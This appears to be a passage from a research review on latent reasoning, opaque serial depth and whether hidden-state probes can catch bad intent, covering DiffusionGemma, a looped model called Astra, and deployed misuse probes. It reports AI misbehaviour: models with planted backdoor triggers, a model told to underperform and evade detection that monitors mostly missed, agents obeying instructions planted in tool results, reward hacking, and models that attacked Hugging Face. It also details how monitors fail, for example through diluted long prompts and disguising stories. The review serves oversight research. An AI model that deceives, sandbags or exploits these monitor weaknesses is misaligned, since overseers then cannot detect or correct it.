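A Coconut model with six latent thoughts runs all its layers seven times between the question and the answer, so its computation is about seven times as deep as when the same network answers directly. Looping also adds depth. Huginn runs about 16 times as many layers with 32 loops as with one.

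The figure for latent thoughts depends on the assumption that they are unreadable. However, the logit lens recovers many intermediate results in arithmetic, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether that is enough to count the thoughts as readable. They suggest judging whether a point is readable by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or by looking at what training rewarded there, since a model that learned to imitate human text will probably use words roughly as people do.

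### A definition that works before training

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, take up the second suggestion and make it stricter. Their paper, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces "natural-language-rooted" nodes, which have to meet three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
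- The point can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training. Coconut fails here, because its latent thoughts can be any vector.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for example by adding several token embeddings together and feeding back the sum.

They also require that training never passes corrections from later steps back through these outputs as if they were continuous numbers. The NLS depth (short for natural-language-rooted node-separated depth) is the length of the longest path that avoids all such nodes. A developer can work it out from the design and the training plan before training starts, whereas testing how readable a model is requires the finished model. Across open-weight models, NLS depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

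The drawback of this convenience is that NLS depth does not reflect most of what happens after the initial training. Reinforcement learning could make a model's written reasoning unintelligible without changing its NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability.

Both measures are also weak evidence of how well a model uses its depth. Huginn is very deep with 32 loops, yet it did poorly on arithmetic without written reasoning. A readable point also doesn't explain the computation around it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe such a point as a snapshot, and a list of snapshots may not show how the model got from one to the next. They also warn that a clever shallow circuit could make a network look less capable of long reasoning than it is in practice.

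### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1 times?

The choice of readable points made a very large difference for DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that writes many tokens at once. It starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 steps. For longer texts, it finishes one canvas before starting another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model from which Google DeepMind adapted it.

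Between steps, DiffusionGemma passes on the current tokens, which anyone can read, and one vector for each position, which nobody can read directly. This vector is an average of token embeddings, weighted by how likely the model thinks each token is:

$$s = \sum_{v} p_v\, e_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $e_v$ is its embedding. If the model is 60% sure of "8" and 40% sure of "9", it passes on $0.6\,e_8 + 0.4\,e_9$. It can therefore keep several options open without showing them in the text.

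| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes that DiffusionGemma runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16. Judging by the two DiffusionGemma figures, each extra step adds 12,435, so the bound for a usual run would be about 160,000 to 210,000, or roughly 8 to 10 times that of Gemma 4. The bounds depend on more than a model's size, since the larger Gemma 4 31B has a bound of only 13,750.

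To test whether the states between steps count as readable, Engels and colleagues restricted what the vectors could carry. In one version, they kept the probabilities of the eight likeliest tokens at each position and set the scores of all the others to a single constant. In another, they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, of which there can be at most 33. In both versions, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, competition mathematics and science. On these tests, the model doesn't need anything in the vectors beyond a short list of tokens and their probabilities. But the results are averages, so some individual problems may still depend on the discarded information.

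A short list of tokens could still be a private code. To check, Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 real user prompts and counted a token as explained if it matched, or closely resembled, a token in the final text within ten positions. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even in the first steps, so most of what passes between steps seems to be guesses at the final text. The test is generous, because commas and other common tokens would often match by chance. With the top-eight rule, many tokens remained unexplained, especially in later steps. By then the model often gave one token nearly all the probability. The other seven were probably noise, but they couldn't rule out that those tokens carried information.

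Sheffield and colleagues' rules appear to lead to a different result. The vectors are weighted sums of embeddings, which their third condition excludes, so DiffusionGemma would get something close to the larger figure whatever the experiments showed. The disagreement is about what a safety measure should do. An experiment can show that one trained model uses a channel in a readable way, while a rule about design also covers how a later version might use it.

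### Readable states, unfamiliar reasoning

Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. *Variable transparency* means understanding the snapshots of a model's state, and *algorithmic transparency* means being able to use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. The restriction test concerns only variable transparency. Algorithmic transparency is harder to achieve for DiffusionGemma than for an ordinary model, because every token on the canvas can change at every step and later tokens can influence earlier ones.

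For example, they asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told the model to give the answer before the reasoning. At the fourth step, the canvas showed 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning below the answer and corrected the answer to 8 (the squares of 21 to 28, leaving out 400 itself). Someone who read only the finished text would think the answer came first.

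In another case, the final text left out an essential step. The model had to continue a sequence whose terms depend on earlier ones, writing "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It often wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following terms, then replaced it with "Gold". Each snapshot of the text was easy to read, but an overseer would have needed the intermediate ones to see how the model calculated the sequence.

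The model sometimes also held two versions of a passage at once. While working on the square numbers, it gave roughly equal probability to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and all the following words were shifted by one position between the two versions. Engels and colleagues have so far seen this only with differences in spacing, not with two different lines of thought.

Despite these differences, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4. To test this, another model read each model's written reasoning and answer. In some tests it had to detect whether a change to the prompt had affected the reasoning, and in others it had to identify a method that any correct solution must use, such as a named theorem. The comparison may be slightly biased against DiffusionGemma because it wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4, which normally makes a model harder to monitor.

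The comparison provides little evidence about reasoning within a single canvas, because most answers filled many canvases, and DiffusionGemma passes written text from one canvas to the next like any other model. The tasks designed to catch actual misbehaviour also provided no comparison, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on them.

Engels and colleagues warn against extending their results to other latent-reasoning models. DiffusionGemma's vectors stay close to the vocabulary because the model builds them from token embeddings, while Coconut feeds its hidden state back directly. Larger canvases, or heavy training that rewards only correct answers, could also make the states less readable. They advise repeating the tests on every new model.

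### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in its forthcoming model Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

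*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) collected other reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened, and Wildeford thought OpenAI should not be moving away from written reasoning. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, which could eventually produce models whose reasoning nobody can read.

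Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker, but said the causes did not depend on changes in architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and his co-authors had asked developers, in a 2025 paper, to report changes of this kind.

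A factor of two is small compared with the 28.6 for DiffusionGemma or what Huginn gains from 32 loops. It would fit either a model that runs its layers twice, as Nanbeige4.2-3B does, or one that simply has more layers than GPT-4. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* takes the middle position that Astra is a step towards more opaque reasoning and that the important question is how big the step is.

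Running a model's layers in a loop may help its reasoning more than the added depth alone suggests. Some questions need two remembered facts, and the model has to find the first before it can look up the second. If the layers that store the second fact come before the layers that produce the first, an ordinary model has already passed them by the time it has the first fact. A looped model goes through them again, so a second pass could help more with such questions than the same number of extra layers at the top.

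The figure also depends on how a looped model stores its attention cache. If each loop has its own cache, the first loop at a new token can read only what the first loop computed at earlier tokens. If the loops share a cache, the first loop may be able to read what the last loop computed at earlier tokens. Each token could then add more serial steps to an unwritten computation, and limiting the number of loops per token would no longer limit the total number of steps. In the statement, Pachocki doesn't say which arrangement Astra uses.

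### Has looping made Astra harder to monitor?

Astra's written reasoning seems less useful to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, shows some decline in monitorability, mostly associated with shorter and less informative reasoning.

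Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses looping but argues that nobody has shown that looping caused the decline. A more capable model may write less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. Astra doesn't always use fewer tokens than Sol, although it needs fewer to reach the same accuracy.

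This is a good argument about the cause, but it is less reassuring about the effect, because less informative text gives a monitor less evidence whatever the reason. Finding the cause would require comparing Astra with a version that had the same training but no loops. That comparison matters because, in the experiments on latent thoughts, several patterns that researchers had credited to feedback also appeared in models without it.

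Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three other reasons why OpenAI is less and less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, but it tries to leave the reasoning unsupervised, and the two are now harder to separate. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

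### What pretraining and architecture contribute

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by Pachocki, examined these causes more systematically. It measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model performs without written reasoning and how much it can control what its written reasoning contains. Improvement on either measure suggests that the model will be harder to monitor.

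Models performed better without written reasoning when their base model had lower perplexity, or prediction error, after pretraining. Some architecture changes also improved this performance. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of performance and control imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

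These results support part of each side's case. Because pretraining has an effect, monitorability would probably have declined even without loops, as Pachocki and Raschka maintain. But if some architectures add to that effect, a developer can make the decline worse by choosing one of them, as the critics feared. The results don't show how much looping contributed in Astra.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles further evidence that models with lower perplexity do more without written reasoning, and also argues that architecture can add to this. The post asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to the length of the tasks their models can complete without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. That would reveal something opaque serial depth can't, because two models with the same depth can differ greatly in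 how much they do with it.

Tests outside OpenAI also show the decline. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make models monitorable while testing frontier models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Pachocki still hopes to make written reasoning easier to monitor, and OpenAI is working on monitors that read a model's internal states directly.

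## Can a monitor detect bad intent in hidden states?

In a small latent-reasoning model, a simple probe detected bad intent that a researcher had planted. Several companies also use probes on deployed models, mainly to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Neither is strong evidence that a probe would detect bad intent that a latent-reasoning model developed on its own.

### What a monitor could report

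| Report | Labels it needs | Methods that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| This run is unusual | A collection of ordinary runs | Distance from ordinary hidden states, or a fitted rule that predicts the next state badly |
| This run resembles a known kind of misbehaviour | Good and bad runs, labelled as such | Probes |
| The model is planning to do X | What the model was planning at each step | Task variables, the logit lens or describing models, with patching to confirm |

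A common way to measure how unusual a hidden state $h$ is takes the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of ordinary states and calculates

$$d^2 = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

Dividing by the covariance accounts for how much each direction normally varies. If ordinary states vary by about 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 is small for the first direction but ten times the usual spread in the second.

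Unusual runs are often harmless. Huginn's tokens failed to settle seven times as often after a long description of a thoughtful assistant, so an alarm triggered by unsettled tokens would go off more often for that harmless prompt. A monitor could also miss misbehaviour if the model misbehaves in many of the runs used to define what is normal.

A probe trained on known misbehaviour has a clearer target, but it may miss kinds that nobody has labelled. A description of the model's plan would be the most useful report, but it is the hardest to get. In arithmetic, researchers can check a decoded 16 against the correct intermediate sum, but they have no similar answer key for a plan to deceive someone. Even for arithmetic, the model trained to describe CODI's thoughts produced mostly wrong descriptions.

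### A model with planted bad intent

Ramjee trained probes to recognise one kind of misbehaviour in a Coconut model based on GPT-2. The training data, MoralChain, contains 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral action. In one, a friend has lent Jack $10,000 to start a business. The moral action is to give the friend $12,000 in thanks, and the immoral one is to say the money went to charity. GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning for each scenario.

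Ramjee then added two trigger tokens. The arming trigger goes with immoral reasoning, and the release trigger lets that reasoning lead to an immoral action.

| Triggers in the prompt | Share of training | Reasoning | Action | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | 20% | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Release | 20% | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
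| Both | 20% | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

With only the arming trigger, the model is supposed to reason immorally and still act well. It learned the immoral reasoning by predicting the written steps that remained at each training stage. The final stage had no written steps, but Ramjee kept drawing 30% of the examples from earlier stages. The tests used six latent thoughts because the conditions differed most clearly with six.

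For each of the six thoughts, Ramjee trained a separate linear probe to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the release trigger. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish runs with only the arming trigger from runs with no trigger, on 1,000 new scenarios. The actions in those two conditions are almost equally moral, so a probe that had only learned to predict the action should fail this test.

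| Latent thought | Accuracy, original conditions | Accuracy, new conditions | Armed runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% | 88.7% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% | 83.9% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% | 70.2% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 8.6% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% | 56.3% | 8.3% |

The last two columns come from Ramjee's counts of individual runs, which don't fully agree with the reported accuracies. The two sets of figures nearly match at the first thought, and both get worse after that. At the sixth thought, the counts imply an accuracy of 74.0%, while the reported accuracy is 58.3%. Averaging all six thoughts before applying a probe gave an accuracy of 68.7%.

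Ramjee interprets the decline as "plan then suppress", in which the model starts with immoral reasoning and then moves towards the moral action. If this is right, a monitor should concentrate on the earliest thoughts.

### What the probe may have detected

A simpler possible explanation for the decline is that the first thought just carries a trace of the arming trigger, which fades in later thoughts. In both training and testing, every run the probe had to flag had that trigger in its prompt, and no other run did. Each thought can access the prompt through attention. Ramjee's design rules out the release trigger as a shortcut, but not the arming trigger.

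A fairer test would use a second arming trigger that had the same effect but was absent from the probe's training data, and a harmless token that the model had seen equally often. A probe for immoral reasoning should respond to the new trigger but not to the harmless token.

It is also unclear whether the immoral actions come from the latent thoughts. Both triggers stay in the prompt, so the model could read them directly when it writes the action. The influence of latent thoughts varies by task and model, so this case needs its own test. A researcher could patch the thoughts from an armed run into a run with only the release trigger. If the action became immoral, the thoughts would be carrying the intent.

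The experiment shows that a model can act well while its latent thoughts differ measurably from those of an ordinary run. But misbehaviour that nobody planted would have no single trigger token and no training data pairing it with one. Ramjee notes that such misbehaviour may look different, and that larger models and other designs, such as CODI and Huginn, may not show the same pattern.

Probes have also done well on ordinary language models with known deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUROCs above 0.99 for detecting sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears) and 0.96 to 0.999 for detecting strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random bad run higher than a random good one. As the title indicates, a probe for lying can miss a model that does harm without lying.

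### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one run in 10,000 is bad. A million runs then contain 100 bad ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good runs. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

In general, if $b$ is the share of runs that are bad, $r$ the share of bad runs that the detector catches and $f$ the share of good runs that it flags, then

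$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Catching every bad run would barely help, because false alarms would still outnumber true ones by about 100 to 1. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one good run in 10,500.

In Ramjee's test, where half of the runs were armed, 90% of the first probe's alarms were correct. If one run in 10,000 were armed, about one in 1,060 of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

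A second check can remove many false alarms. If a reviewer confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain, so 47% of the confirmed alarms are true. This assumes the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The reviewer can look for the plan in written reasoning, but when the reasoning is latent, they have only the prompt, the answer and any actions, which may all look innocent if the model hasn't yet acted on its plan.

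*Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm triggers only a minor response, such as having the model retry the step. A monitor that shuts down a session or calls in a person has to be much more precise.

### A good score can hide a useless alarm

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector can catch bad runs at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Suppose every bad run scores higher than 92% of good runs but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold low enough to catch a bad run also flags at least 8% of good ones.

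Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found something similar in an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. A probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out instructions planted in the tool results it read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once in ten attempts. A threshold meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% on new data. Gao considers the test too small to be conclusive because the plan called for at least 40 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

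Repeated checks make false alarms more common. If each check has a false-alarm rate $p$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is $1 - (1-p)^n$. With a 5% rate per check, this chance is 40.1% over ten checks. A probe that runs at every token makes thousands of checks. Neighbouring tokens give similar scores, however, so this chance grows more slowly than the formula suggests. Developers can avoid the problem by measuring false alarms per session.

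Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless runs. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above $\alpha$ is then at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 runs. To have the same confidence that it is below 0.01%, the rate needed in the base-rate example, the developer needs about 30,000. This guarantee holds only for runs like those in the sample, and it does not cover how many bad runs the detector would catch.

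### Probes in deployed models

Google DeepMind developed probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), a linear probe missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts but 99.13% in very long ones. The probe averaged its score over all tokens, so a short request inside a huge amount of code hardly affected the result.

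Scoring each prompt by the probe's highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens lowered the misses in long prompts to 3.03%. This fix depends on the exact design, since a related one flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. The ten-token probe also missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error by sending the least certain 8% of cases to a language model, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic also uses probes as a first check before a larger model, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that a linear probe resisted attacks almost as well as separate classifier models but flagged more harmless science questions.

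Reflection AI's probe for its Beam model has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled passages (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). They tested two settings, meant to flag 1% or 5% of difficult but harmless sessions. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 65.0%.

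At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions but only 72.7% of harmful deployment sessions. It also flagged 1.32% of harmless deployment sessions, compared with 0.09% of a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, about 7% of flagged sessions would be harmful at a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, and about 0.5% at a rate of 1.32%.

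*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes classifiers for internal training and testing that check every token a model produces and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. The whole system adds roughly 20% to the computation of running the monitored models. OpenAI reportedly built Astra with loops, so these classifiers may already be running on a looped model.

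OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the first layer of the company's production monitoring missed most cases in which OpenAI had told Astra to do worse than it could. The layer caught almost none of these cases on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. On programming tasks it caught fewer than half, and only 2.1% when the prompt also told Astra to avoid detection. The layer received the full record of each run, so these figures don't measure hidden-state probes alone.

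The Gemini and Beam figures are for misuse by people, which is easier to label because the request is in the text. Alfano and colleagues say that detecting a model that deliberately evades its monitor is a separate question, which they haven't tested.

### Retraining and new tasks

A probe reads particular directions in the hidden state. If retraining moves the same information to other directions, much as in the earlier rotation example, the probe stops working even though the model behaves as before.

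Smaller changes can also make a threshold unreliable. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average flags 1% of harmless runs. If retraining raises all those scores by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 3.4%.

Testing a probe on new tasks can reveal that it relies on a shortcut. For example, a probe that learned to recognise Ramjee's arming trigger would miss any bad intent that arose without the trigger. Training a model to get low scores from a probe is even riskier, because the model may learn to misbehave in ways the probe doesn't detect.

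*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests detectors of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training objective) on fine-tuned versions of a model that were not used to build the detectors. As the share of bad training examples grew, the internal signal changed differently in the Falcon, Llama and Qwen models, so a threshold set on one may be wrong for another.

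After retraining a model, a developer can check an old probe by collecting fresh runs with known labels, training a new probe on some of them, and comparing both probes on the rest.

| Old probe | New probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The old probe still detects these kinds of misbehaviour |
| Fails | Works | The information is still there, but the old probe or its threshold is out of date |
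| Fails | Fails | This type of probe can't find the information, or the labels are poor |

A probe should be compared with a classifier that reads only the text, using the same test. If the classifier does equally well, the probe may be detecting the topic of the conversation rather than bad intent. As Gao notes, hidden states can't contain information that was missing from the input, so a probe's advantage is that it can use computation the model has already done.

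Fresh cases can't reveal how a probe would handle misbehaviour that nobody knows how to produce or label.

### Full access but few labels

There is good reason for optimism because developers, unlike neuroscientists, have complete access to the system and can replay a run exactly. Probes also add little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Running the Beam probe on its own graphics processor slowed the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 users.

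Replaying runs can provide some labels without written reasoning. A researcher could give a model the same task twice and state in one version that nobody will check the result. If the model cheats only in that version, the researcher has a labelled pair of runs. This works only for intent that a change in the prompt brings out. A probe trained on such pairs could also learn to detect the added sentence rather than the intent, as Ramjee's probe may have detected the trigger.

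The main reason for doubt is that the best results depend on labels from text. A language model labelled Alfano and colleagues' training data by reading the conversations. When the researchers read passages from harmful sessions that were labelled harmless but flagged by the probe, many appeared to be harmful. Latent thoughts can't be read this way, so if a probe flagged one in a run where the model behaved well, nobody could read it to check whether the probe or the label was wrong.

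"Chain of Thought Monitorability" treats latent reasoning as a threat to oversight even if training does not encourage models to hide their reasoning, because latent-reasoning models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". The paper recommends that developers consider whether to go ahead with such a design and document the decision if they release the model. It also calls for research on hybrid designs that keep some reasoning visible.

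Another of its suggestions is to check whether the words that a text monitor identifies as important also stand out in the model's hidden states. In a hybrid design, developers could still do this wherever the model writes text. The greater the opaque serial depth between passages of text, the more reasoning this check would miss.
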